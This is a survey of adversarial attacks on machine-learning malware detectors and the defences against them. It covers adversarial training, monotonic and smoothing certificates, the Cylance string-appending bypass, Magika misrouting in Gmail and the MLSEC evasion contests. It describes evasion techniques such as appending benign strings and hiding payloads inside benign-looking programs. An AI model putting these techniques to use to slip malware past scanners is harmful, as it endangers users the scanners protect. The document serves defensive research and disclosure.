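Most files that a detector scans have not been altered by these attacks, so a hardened detector also has to do well on unaltered files. Tong and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one. It stayed above 99% for the structural detectors trained on altered vectors, but Hidost's detection rate fell considerably at false positive rates below 1%, where a usable detector has to operate. Holding the conserved features fixed recovered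 much of the loss. Training on real files altered by EvadeML caused almost no loss.

Training on realistic adversarial examples sometimes lowered performance on ordinary samples more than training on unrealistic ones did. For the Virut botnet, training on FENCE's valid vectors reduced the area under the curve from 80% to 72%, while training on the gradient attack's invalid vectors reduced it only to 79%. On Windows malware, training with AIMED raised ordinary accuracy slightly, from 90.6% to 91.2%. The accuracy of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' antivirus model rose from 99.0% to 99.1%, which they attribute partly to the extra rounds of training. Accuracy combines missed malware with false alarms, so these accuracy figures don't show whether the false positive rate changed.

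The Android detectors lost more performance when hardened. *REPLICANT* reports the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the malware and raises few false alarms. In the first month after training, hardening with the agent lowered the average F1 from 80.4 to 74.8. A random forest lost less than two points, while Sec-SVM, the version of DREBIN with evenly spread weights, fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

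Over three years, concept drift harmed detection far more than hardening did. The undefended detectors averaged an F1 score of 26.7, and the hardened ones 29.5. Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps raised the undefended average to 49.8. But retraining hardened detectors on ordinary new apps raised their evasion rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of attacks to each monthly update kept the evasion rate at 0.6%, with an F1 score of 49.0.

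The last result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the attacker in that experiment learned a strategy at the start and never adjusted it. Against detectors hardened in the same way, a fixed strategy succeeded with 0.1% of the malware, while a newly trained one succeeded with 9.9%.

Li and colleagues give the clearest figures on how much hardening reduces ordinary detection. They set every detector's threshold for the same false positive rate before comparing detection. Hardening against the small pixel shifts lowered detection by up to 8 percentage points, and hardening against the larger ones lowered it by 10 to 16. Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise lowered it by at most 4 points. When they altered the older malware as well, MalGuise's success rate fell only from 5.1% to 3.2%. Ordinary detection dropped by 32 to 44 points, and each monthly update took 18.4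 hours instead of 0.76. Whether even a small loss in detection is worthwhile depends on how many incoming files are adversarial.

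## Mathematical guarantees: using what the attacker cannot do

Adversarial training left many detectors open to attacks that differed from the ones in their training data. A certificate would prevent this, because it is a proof that no permitted change to a file alters the detector's verdict. Researchers working on images turned to certificates after many of their defences failed. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) recall in *RS-Del* that new attacks defeated six of the nine defences accepted at a major machine learning conference in 2018, months before the conference took place.

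If F(z) is the detector's verdict on a file z, and N(z) is a set of altered versions of that file, the certificate states that

F(z′) = F(z) for every z′ in N(z).

The proof protects a defender only if N(z) contains the changes that attackers make, so N(z) should cover as much of the manipulation set as possible.

### Why image certificates say little about files

For images, N(x) usually contains every picture within a fixed distance of the original. Huang and colleagues cite a method that correctly classifies 71% of test photographs under any change with a Euclidean length of up to 127/255. Changing a single pixel by about half the brightness range produces a change of that length.

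Such a certificate assumes that all inputs have the same length and that their entries are continuous quantities. Files vary in length, and adding 0.07 to a byte does not produce a valid byte. Counting the positions at which two files differ avoids fractions but overstates the size of insertions. If an attacker inserts 99 in front of the bytes 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, every position changes, although the attacker made only one edit.

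*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also rejects such certificates because malware authors don't have to keep their changes small. A useful guarantee has to either count edits the way an attacker makes them or hold for additions of any size.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

Attackers can easily add a function call to a program, but to remove one they must find another way to do its job. They also want the detector to miss malware, and gain nothing when it flags a harmless program. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) exploit both facts by training a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when the value of a feature rises.

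The proof that additions cannot disguise malware from such a detector needs two assumptions:

- The attacker's edits never lower a feature, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) in every position of the vector.
- The classification function is monotonic, so x ≤ x′ implies g(x) ≤ g(x′).

If the detector flags the original file, then g(φ(z)) ≥ τ. It follows that g(φ(z′)) ≥ g(φ(z)) ≥ τ, so the detector flags the altered file too. This holds however much the attacker adds, even if the attacker has full knowledge of the detector.

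An invented example with two features shows the drawback. Feature a is 1 if an app sends text messages, and feature b is 1 if it contains a popular chat library; otherwise each is 0. An ordinary linear detector uses the score 2a − 3b, and a monotonic one uses 2a. Both flag apps that score 1 or more.

| App | a | b | Ordinary detector | Monotonic detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1 | 0 | 2, malicious | 2, malicious |
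| Malware with the library added | 1 | 1 | −1, benign | 2, malicious |
| Genuine chat app | 1 | 1 | −1, benign | 2, malicious |

The monotonic detector stops the attack but raises a false alarm on the chat app. Different weights would not help, because any monotonic detector that flags (1, 0) must also flag (1, 1). The defender needs another feature that the malware has and the chat app lacks, such as a call to an expensive number.

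*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* also proves the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one working on suitably transformed features. Suitable features can be as simple as the robust detector's verdict, with 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. No permitted edit can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and a detector that repeats it is monotonic. In principle, then, a monotonic detector can be as accurate as any robust one. But the proof assumes a good robust detector already exists and doesn't show how to find one.

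### Choosing features that only go up

Incer and colleagues went through 13 categories of features from the website VirusTotal, some taken from the file and some from running it in a sandbox, and kept eight. For example, they dropped network addresses because malware authors can move their servers, and file header details because these are easy to change in either direction.

The researchers had to redesign some features. An attacker can easily switch from one packing tool to another, which lowers one feature and raises another, so they merged all packers into a single feature. They also merged functions that a program imports at the start with those it loads while running. They reversed the digital signature features, so that each is 1 if a given trusted company has *not* signed the program. Removing a signature then raises the score, and an attacker would have to obtain one to lower it.

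The guarantee depends on such judgements being correct. Incer and colleagues assumed that attackers could not get a trusted signature, but Microsoft describes attackers who impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and names LockerGoga, a strain of ransomware, as an example of signed malware. Incer and colleagues accepted only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, which makes evasion through signing harder but not impossible.

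A monotonic classifier gives no protection if its features are unsuitable. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tested one on EMBER's features, which include the proportion of each byte value in a file. An attacker can lower one proportion by adding other bytes. Eight black-box attacks together got 26.5% of the malware past monotonic decision trees and 25% past ordinary ones. With 40 features that the researchers chose because they are hard to lower, no attack succeeded against the monotonic trees, but their area under the curve was only 76%, compared with 92% for ordinary trees on the same features. The ordinary trees missed just 1% of the attacked malware, so in this test the guarantee prevented few additional evasions and made the classifier much worse at separating malware from benign files.

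#### Non-negative networks

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) obtained monotonicity by resetting any negative weight to zero during training. They tested the method on a detector that looks for particular six-byte sequences. Adding the 41 most benign sequences hid every malicious file from the ordinary version, but no addition could hide a file from the non-negative version. The constraint lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 91.1%.

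The same constraint on MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, cut the evasion rate from 95.4% to 0.6% and accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%. According to the proof, the evasion rate should have been zero. Fleshman and colleagues traced the difference to the padding that brings every file to the same length. The network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malicious training files were shorter on average. Appended bytes replace some of the padding, so the attacker was removing a feature as well as adding some, and random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

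*Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other studies also evaded the non-negative MalConv by appending bytes, and attributes this to the layer that turns each byte into a vector. MalConv also reads a file in consecutive blocks of 500 bytes, so one byte inserted near the beginning changes the content of every later block and may weaken the responses that identified the file as malware. Fleshman and colleagues expected their defence to cope with insertions between functions, but the proof does not cover them.

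The method also works against spam. In two collections of emails, adding four to seven innocent words got all spam past an ordinary filter, but a non-negative filter stopped the attack completely. The non-negative constraint lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 82.6% on one collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other. For images, Fleshman and colleagues found limited benefits, and stronger attacks defeat the method. An attacker can darken a pixel as easily as brighten it, so the defender can't rule out either direction of change.

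### What monotonicity costs in practice

Incer and colleagues trained their detectors on files from before a given date and tested them on files from immediately after it. On average over five dates between 2013 and 2014, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1.0%, while an ordinary detector caught 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points "the cost of security", although some of it comes from the features they dropped rather than from monotonicity.

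Flagging a file if either detector flagged it recovered most of the loss. One combination of detectors caught 73% of the malware at a false positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector alone caught 56%, and no addition could hide those files. An attacker could still disguise the other 17%, which only the other detector caught.

How much accuracy a detector loses by being monotonic depends heavily on the data. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports an average accuracy of 99% for monotonic detectors on a small collection of PDF files, with a false positive rate below 2%. A small collection may contain few harmless files that resemble malware, so this result is weak evidence that monotonic detectors would perform as well in general.

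Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to reduce the cost by changing how a detector combines features. Their detector, MalSets, takes the text strings that DREBIN extracts from an Android app. A general-purpose language model turns each string s into numbers, and a small trained network converts these into a vector h(s) with 200 entries. For each position j, the detector keeps only the largest value found in the app's set of strings S:

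rⱼ(S) = max hⱼ(s) over all s in S.

Adding strings can raise this maximum but never lower it. The score is a weighted sum of the 200 maxima with no negative weights, so it can't fall either. The network h can be as complicated as the defender likes, because an added string does not change the vectors of the strings already there. When the model used the maxima but allowed negative weights, a white-box attack disguised 96.5% of the detected malware.

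Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them over the 30 months to the end of 2024, updating each detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps. The monotonic detectors withstood all five attacks, each of which could transplant up to 100 pieces of benign code. The table shows the F1 scores, in percent, on unaltered apps.

| Type of detector | Ordinary | Monotonic |
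|---|---|---|
| DREBIN's linear classifier | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Neural network on a fixed list of features | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

MalSets still loses a fifth of its F1 score, but it scores slightly higher than the ordinary detectors in the table. One reason is that it can use strings it has never seen, and 85% of the distinct strings in the test period did not occur in the training year. With the usual list of 10,000 features, for 32% of the malware, some benign app appears to have every feature the malware has, so a monotonic detector cannot flag the malware without also flagging that app. With every string included, the share falls to 3%. But a list of 100,000 features gave almost the same F1 score as reading every string, so the language model may not be essential.

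When the researchers disguised every malicious app and let them enter the monthly training, the ordinary version of MalSets saw its score fall from 48.1 to 36.7. The score fell to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps look benign enough to avoid selection for labelling. The monotonic version stayed at 38.4. Its advantage in the first case was less than two points even though all the malware was disguised, so a defender who encounters few adversarial files would do better with the ordinary version.

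#### Use in a product

Microsoft put its first monotonic models into the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing Incer and colleagues as the inspiration. It later used three, and says one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Microsoft acknowledges that these models detect less malware overall, so it runs them alongside ordinary ones and uses another learned model to combine the results.

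The guarantee applies to the whole product if one monotonic model can block a file by itself, but if benign verdicts from other models can outvote that model, an attacker may still succeed by adding harmless content. It is unclear from Microsoft's description which case applies.

### Voting on copies with missing bytes

Smoothing relies on a limit on the number of edits rather than on their direction. Huang and colleagues delete each byte of a file at random with probability p, classify what is left, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the majority verdict. The classifier is a version of MalConv trained on files with missing bytes.

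Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and what is left is the same as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes. If a share μ of the copies of the original file received the verdict "malicious", the share for the altered file is at least

μ − (1 − pʳ).

The verdict is safe while this stays above one half, which gives

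r < log(1.5 − μ) / log p.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same bound holds for any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. Inserting one byte therefore counts as one edit, even though it shifts the rest of the file. With p = 99.5%, a unanimous vote certifies up to 138 edits, and a vote of 90% certifies up to 101. There are too many possible deletions to check them all, so the researchers estimate μ from another 4,000 random copies. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% probability.

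| Probability of deleting a byte | Accuracy on unaltered files | Median number of certified edits |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9% | no certificate |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 |

At 99.5%, the detector was correct and certifiably safe against 128 edits for 91% of the files. On a second collection, certifying a median of 68 edits reduced accuracy more, from 98.9% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues could also raise the median for malicious files to 582 edits without losing accuracy, by giving up some protection for benign verdicts, which attackers have little reason to overturn.

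The median of 137 edits is about 0.06% of a file's size. This covers the typical size of two published attacks that alter only the header, but other attacks change tens of kilobytes to several megabytes. Better training cannot remove this limit, because even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee requires pʳ to be above one half. Each copy can therefore keep only about 0.69/r of the bytes. To certify 10,000 edits to a 340-kilobyte file, the detector would have to judge each copy from about 24 bytes. For a million edits, it would have less than one byte on average.

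Smoothing may still help against attacks larger than the certified size. In tests with six published attacks, most of them far larger than the certificate allows, four evaded the smoothed detector less often than they evaded ordinary MalConv. This evidence is experimental, so a new attack may do better.

### Voting on pieces of a file

*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead cut the file into pieces, classify each piece and take a majority vote. There are few enough pieces to classify all of them, so the certificate is exact and needs no random sampling.

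An attacker who alters k pieces can turn at most k votes from "malicious" to "benign", which shrinks the majority by 2k. The verdict is therefore safe if

(malicious votes) − (benign votes) > 2k.

Suppose a one-megabyte file is split into 50 pieces of 20,000 bytes each, and the vote is 40 to 10. The attacker can alter any 14 pieces without changing the result. A continuous patch of up to 260,000 bytes touches no more than 14 pieces, so the certificate covers it. But changing one byte in each of 15 pieces might produce a tie, so the certificate does not cover that change. Huang and colleagues object to the method because few attacks on malware detectors are limited to one patch, and many published ones change bytes in several places.

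Appended content doesn't change the original pieces, but it adds new votes. In the example, 30 new pieces that all look benign would produce a tie, so the guarantee holds only for appended content shorter than 600,000 bytes. An insertion in the middle can be worse, because it shifts the boundaries of all later pieces unless its length is a multiple of the piece size.

A defender could remove the limit on appended content by flagging a file if *any* piece looks malicious. This rule is monotonic, like the maximum in MalSets, and has a similar drawback. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of benign pieces independently of one another, it would flag about 39% of benign files with 50 pieces.

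*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) compares a smoothed detector with an ordinary one on clean data and under synthetic noise. Random noise is easier to resist than changes chosen by an attacker.

### Packing, rewriting and other changes outside the proofs

Packing hides a program's readable strings and most of its imports, which lowers static feature values and violates the first assumption of the monotonic proof. Packing also changes far more bytes than smoothing can certify. Fleshman and colleagues exclude packing from their threat model and refer defenders to dynamic analysis.

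Incer and colleagues partly cover packing, because it raises their packer feature and the sandbox still records what the program does when it runs. But malware that stays inactive in the sandbox produces fewer runtime features. MalSets relies on static analysis alone, and Herzog and colleagues exclude removal and obfuscation (disguising the code itself). They also exclude poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious features in benign training apps to influence what the detector learns. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because it protects the detector only after training.

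A malware author with the source code can also rewrite a program to do the same job with different functions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* gives the example of replacing one Windows function for creating files with a close equivalent. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's. A monotonic detector that uses the two counts separately therefore has no guarantee against the replacement, but the sum of the counts stays the same.

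ERDALT, a method from the same paper, learns such combinations from examples of attacks and passes them to a monotonic network. On EMBER's features, it raised the share of malware still detected under all eight attacks from 82% for an ordinary network to 96%, and the area under the curve from 91.6% to 93.0%. The guarantee holds only if the training examples include every change in the features that a permitted edit can cause. If an attacker finds a substitute function that the defender has not seen, the proof no longer applies.

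## Tests on products in use

Researchers built or retrained almost all the detectors described so far. Antivirus products are harder to study, because vendors rarely publish their models and a customer usually sees only whether the product blocked a file. In a product, the learned model works alongside signatures, lists of known programs and other checks. Tests on products can therefore uncover weaknesses in how a vendor combines these parts, which an experiment on a single classifier would miss.

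### Cylance and the strings from a game

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber published a way to get most malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry. They wanted to test a product that relied almost entirely on machine learning. Ashkenazy says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that they chose Cylance's because it was well known and easy to obtain, and that the project took about a week.

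Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) examines a product whose model ran on the customer's computer, so the researchers could extract it and use the product's own code to score any file. The product turned a Windows program into 7,000 features, and a neural network combined them into a score from −1 (most malicious) to 1 (most benign). A separate mechanism could then override the network, allowing or blocking the file if it was close enough to one of a few dozen known families of programs.

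Many of the 7,000 features depended on which text strings a file contained, and an attacker can easily add strings. But the model stored its strings only in scrambled form, so the researchers could not read off which ones made a file look benign. They found a clue in the list of known families, where one entry had the name of an online game, which they later identified as Rocket League. They guessed that the product had once raised false alarms about the game, and that Cylance had since trained the main network to treat it as benign. Appending about 60 kilobytes of the game's strings to a version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, was enough to raise its score from −0.85 to almost 1.

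Sources disagree about how often this worked. Skylight's summary gives a success rate of 100% for the ten leading malware samples of May 2019, but the same article later says that "almost all" of them changed from malicious to benign. For another 384 malicious files, Skylight gives a rate of close to 90%, or 88.5% after the researchers had appended the strings several times. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* puts the rate for those files at over 83%, possibly the result of appending the strings only once. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that publicises software flaws, cites a rate of about 85%, and a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests.

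The notice does not describe the files Cylance used, so the difference may reflect a different selection of malware. It hardly changes the practical conclusion, because an attacker with several programs needs only one that evades detection, and the CERT Coordination Center considers the effort low at either rate.

The two companies also disagreed about what Skylight had found. Skylight called it a "universal bypass" but not a software vulnerability, so it published the finding without warning the vendor. BlackBerry (2019) called it a vulnerability but not a universal bypass, because it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also treated it as a vulnerability (*Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability*, 2019). Skylight had run some of its altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped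 them.

#### An adversarial example or a faulty allow-list

A list of permitted programs led the researchers to the game, but the strings they appended changed the score of the main network, so the problem was not just a badly designed allow-list. Skylight considered attacking the list itself but thought this had little chance of success, because the malware would have had to resemble the game in thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The attack on the main network exploited the weakness that Arp and colleagues had described in DREBIN, where benign features can outweigh malicious ones.

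The CERT Coordination Center similarly regards excessive reliance on a few details as a common weakness of machine learning, though it says Cylance had made some unusual design choices to permit certain programs. According to Dark Reading's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Skylight did not think the allow-list was a fatal flaw in itself. The product failed because no signatures or other rules checked the model's conclusion.

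Under the broad definition by Gilmer and colleagues, the altered files were adversarial examples, since the researchers designed them to cause a mistake. But they have little in common with the usual image attack, because Skylight used no gradient, did not try to keep the change small, and added the same strings to every file. The allow-list may have helped cause the weakness if Cylance retrained the network to accommodate the game. That is Skylight's guess, and the researchers had no access to the training process.

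#### The fix

Cylance responded within three days. Its fix added controls to the software that parses files so that manipulated features would not affect the score, changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. All three changes concern the features and the model, which again suggests that deleting the game from the allow-list would not have been enough.

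The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the game's strings from working and to make similar attacks harder to find. However, it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", because Cylance's neural network was similar to networks that attackers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. It also thought the researchers' method would probably expose usable features in other products. It said there was some evidence that deception remains fairly easy despite the structure of network traffic, but it knew of no public evidence on whether the same holds for the structure of files.

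The centre therefore assumed that findings from other fields, mainly image recognition, would also apply to malware. Laboratory attacks that append bytes to programs, including one from 2018, suggest that it was right about static detectors.

Ashkenazy thought that Cylance could quickly block the known strings, but that attackers would easily get around the block. Removing the bias would require making the model depend much less on strings, then retraining and testing it. In September 2019, Skylight reported that its method still worked on the home edition, but that it couldn't check the business edition. The day before, BlackBerry had announced in *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) that it had asked the testing firm SE Labs to examine the fix.

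### A vendor attacks its own kind of model

A vendor can test its own model without extracting it from a product. In *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), Kaspersky attacked a neural network its staff had built to resemble the one in its products. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, using features including header fields, section statistics and strings from each file.

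The test used a threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, far stricter than in most academic experiments. At that threshold, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection. The attack followed the network's gradient and could only add sections and strings. With full knowledge of the network, the attack succeeded for about 89% of the malware the network had detected. Adding only strings succeeded for 80%, and adding only sections for about 73%.

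Kaspersky also tested an attack by someone who knows less: how the product computes its features, but not the model that uses them. This is realistic when the product computes features on the customer's computer and sends them to the vendor's servers for a verdict. The attacker scans a collection of files with the product, uses the verdicts to train substitute models, and attacks those models. The resulting examples evaded the original network about as often as before, and in some cases more often, although the attack took more steps.

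Unlike Cylance's model, this network had no single addition that made most malware look benign. The researchers averaged the sections that had worked for individual files, but the result worked for only 17% of the malware. Using a separate average for each group of similar sections raised this to 25–30%. An attacker would therefore have to adapt the additions to each file, which a program can do automatically.

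These rates apply to feature vectors. The attack respected some constraints on real files, for instance that an attacker can add strings but not easily remove them. But it changed one position in Kaspersky's feature vector at a time, while adding a real string changes several. Kaspersky says that the difference hardly matters in practice, but the article does not describe running the altered malware.

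When Kaspersky tested defences, neither training a new network on the old one's scores nor adding random noise to the training data had much effect. A third defence looked for files whose scores varied a lot when random parts of the network were switched off. It caught half of the adversarial files but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware files. The comparison included no harmless programs, so it does not show how many of them the check would flag.

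The article ends with the claim that fooling a model "will not, by itself, lead to misclassification" of malware by Kaspersky's products, because they also use other kinds of analysis and send difficult cases to human analysts. Kaspersky sells these products and presents no measurements to support the claim. The 89% figure is more believable because it reflects badly on the company's own technology, although Kaspersky also chose which network to attack.

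### Google's file-type classifier

A malware scanner can also fail because of a model that does not classify files as malicious or benign. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) studied such a model in Gmail in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. Most of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind.

Gmail receives too many attachments to run every advanced scanner on each one. It first checks an attachment against signatures. Classifiers then determine the file's type so that Gmail can send it to a scanner for that type. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that distinguishes 113 file types. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner for Windows programs, which looks for other signs of malice. The attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner because the file never reaches it.

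Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail used the same parameters, so attackers had full knowledge of a model in a system with very many users. Nasr and colleagues adapted a gradient method first developed to find text that makes language models produce unwanted output. Bytes, like words, are discrete, so the method uses the gradient only to select promising replacements, then tests them and keeps the best.

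When the attack could change any byte, five bytes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files. Many such changes would break the file, so Nasr and colleagues next restricted the attack to bytes that do not affect the file's function, such as those in comments. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, Word documents and Linux programs. The attack then needed 13 bytes to reach 90%. It always succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes. The two experiments used different files, but they suggest that an attacker needs only about eight more bytes to keep the file valid.

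The numbers are so small partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, taken from the beginning, middle and end of the file. Thirteen bytes are therefore almost 1% of what it reads, even in a large file. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the number of bytes is a good measure of an attacker's effort, and use it mainly to compare defences.

#### One delivery through Gmail

With Gmail's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another, and it arrived. Besides fooling Magika, they had to mislead the older tools that identify file types by simple patterns. They also removed the file's extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with the usual PDF extension straight to the PDF scanner. After these changes, the file might not open automatically on the recipient's computer, although it opened correctly on one version of Linux.

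This shows that the attack can work on the whole system, but not how often it would. The researchers had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that signatures would not stop it. That makes it harder to tell how much the misrouting contributed to the PDF's delivery.

#### What Google deployed

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to keep publishing Magika without helping attackers. One option was to use a retrained version in Gmail and keep its parameters secret. Against this defense, attacks developed on one substitute model and limited to ten bytes succeeded 35% of the time. But an attacker could reverse most of the drop in success rate by training several substitutes and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads failed for the same reason.

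Adversarial training protected the model only against changes no larger than those it was trained on. Training it on changes of ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it on changes of 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. The researchers considered these losses too large for a service the size of Gmail.

The chosen defence scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies ten or more. One round spreads the effect of a changed byte to others around it but leaves enough of the original pattern for the model to recognise the file type. In tests, an attacker who knew everything about the method except the key, and who trained 512 substitute models with other keys, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed the defence in Gmail,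 where it adds less than a microsecond per file.

The improvement from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes comes from both a more robust model and a less informed attacker, who knew the deployed model exactly before the change and had to guess at it afterwards. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the key and the model, or by submitting a great many files and observing the results. They only wanted to ensure that the file-type classifier was no longer the weakest part of the system.

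This attack only partly fits the usual account of malware evasion. The attacker still has to keep a malicious file working, but the target is a general classifier that could also sort files in an archive. Improving the malware detectors would not have prevented the attack.

### The evasion competitions

In the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, held every year from 2019 to 2022, outsiders attacked unfamiliar detectors under the same rules. Although the detectors were not products, the competition used an independent sandbox to check whether the altered malware still worked, which most laboratory studies do not do.

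Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to alter them so that the competing models labelled them benign. They scored one point for each model that an altered program evaded, but only if the program left the same traces in the sandbox as the original, such as the same changes to the system.

| Year | Models attacked | People registered | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | about 70 | 150 of 150 points |
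| 2020 | 3 | about 60 | 150 of 150 points |
| 2021 | 6 | more than 120 | 196 of 300 points |

#### 2019: published models

The first contest used MalConv, its non-negative version and decision trees trained on EMBER features, and contestants had full access to all three. MRG Effitas, one of the organisers, reported in *Machine learning evasion contest* that 11 people evaded at least one model. The winner was William Fleshman, lead author of the paper that proposed the non-negative version of MalConv. Successful contestants appended data, added sections from benign programs or packed the malware.

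*Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the contest announcement from Endgame, the security company that supplied the models, warned that none of them was good enough for a product. The organisers had set the thresholds so that every contest file counted as malware, so the two neural networks flagged more than half of all benign files. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) confirmed this on a fresh installation of Windows, where MalConv flagged 71% of the programs, its non-negative version flagged 88%, and the decision trees flagged none.

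Ceschin and colleagues also scored 150 points. They embedded each malicious program as data in a new, ordinary-looking program that launched it when run. They then added material from benign files. The malware still worked after these changes, whereas some packers had broken it.

#### 2020: models from other contestants

Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI organised the second contest and invited participants to submit their own detectors. A detector had to flag fewer than 1% of benign files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and answer within five seconds. Only two submissions qualified, and the organisers added the EMBER trees. Attackers could query the two submitted models but not inspect them.

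Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, describe how they won. Appending material, which had worked well the year before, earned only 44 points. Hiding the malware inside another program defeated the EMBER trees. To evade the other two models, they made the outer program resemble the Windows calculator and encoded the malware so that its strings were unreadable. They reached 150 points with 741 queries. But one of the three models was their own, so they knew its weaknesses.

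The contest also showed that results depend heavily on the functionality check. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that a programming error made the system accept all altered files during the last five days, even those that crashed. The organisers noticed only after they had named another contestant as the winner. After they excluded the invalid files, nobody else had more than 47 points.

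A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won the prize for the best detector. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes its system, which combined several classifiers with a defence that took earlier submissions into account.

Ceschin and colleagues then tested whether adversarial training would have improved their own detector. They added 594 altered files from the 2019 contest to its training data. The detector had previously missed all of the team's 2020 files, and after this training it caught every one. But its false positive rate on clean Windows programs rose from 0.1% to 78.5%. A detector that flags so many harmless programs would catch most malware by accident, so it may have learned very little about adversarial files. The result illustrates the danger of training on malware made to look like Windows programs without checking the false positive rate on genuine ones.

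#### 2021: better defences or more false alarms

Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) announced that the third contest would add a phishing track, in which attackers altered fraudulent web pages. Nobody had a perfect score with malware this time. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that the leading contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 programs past all six models. The best models missed fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions.

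Kaspersky, which competed as an attacker, describes the models less favourably in *How we took part in MLSEC and (almost) won*. The models often flagged ordinary applications such as Notepad and Paint, and the detector that won the defence prize flagged most of the clean files Kaspersky's team tried. That detector had stayed within the 1% limit on false alarms on the organisers' hidden test files, but Kaspersky suspects that these files resembled the public data on which contestants had trained. Part of the apparent progress since 2020 may therefore come from models flagging more files in general, including clean ones.

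The team first used the gradient method from its earlier study, this time building real files. The method worked on several models the team had trained for practice but on only one of the six in the contest. The other five may have relied on different features or ignored added sections. The result was much weaker than the 89% on Kaspersky's own network, mainly because the team no longer knew how the targets worked.

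The team then tried simpler changes that made malware resemble a clean Windows program. One of them exploited the way EMBER assigns many section names to a limited number of slots. Some names add to the number in a slot and others subtract from it, so a new section with a suitable name can cancel out the contribution of an existing one. Defenders therefore cannot assume that adding material only raises these features.

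These changes would have earned Kaspersky's team about 180 points, enough for second place. But some of the altered programs did not behave correctly in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth. Technical problems had forced it to test its files on a different system beforehand. Even so, the result is direct evidence that experienced specialists can lose much of their success when someone else checks whether the malware still works.

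Phishing pages were easier to disguise than malware. Four contestants got a perfect score, and most needed only five to eight queries for each evasion. An altered page had to look exactly the same as the original, which a computer can check by comparing screenshots. The contrast fits the view that checking a program takes more work than checking a picture, but it does not prove that malware is harder to alter, because the phishing models were different and perhaps weaker. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* reports that the organisers dropped the malware track in 2022 and added one for face recognition.

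### Which part of a product failed

Researchers often test products by uploading a file to VirusTotal before and after altering it, and counting how many scanners detect each version. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, did this with a Petya ransomware sample. They used the EMBER decision trees to choose benign material to add, and did not optimise the file against any product. The number of scanners detecting the sample fell from 59 to 40.

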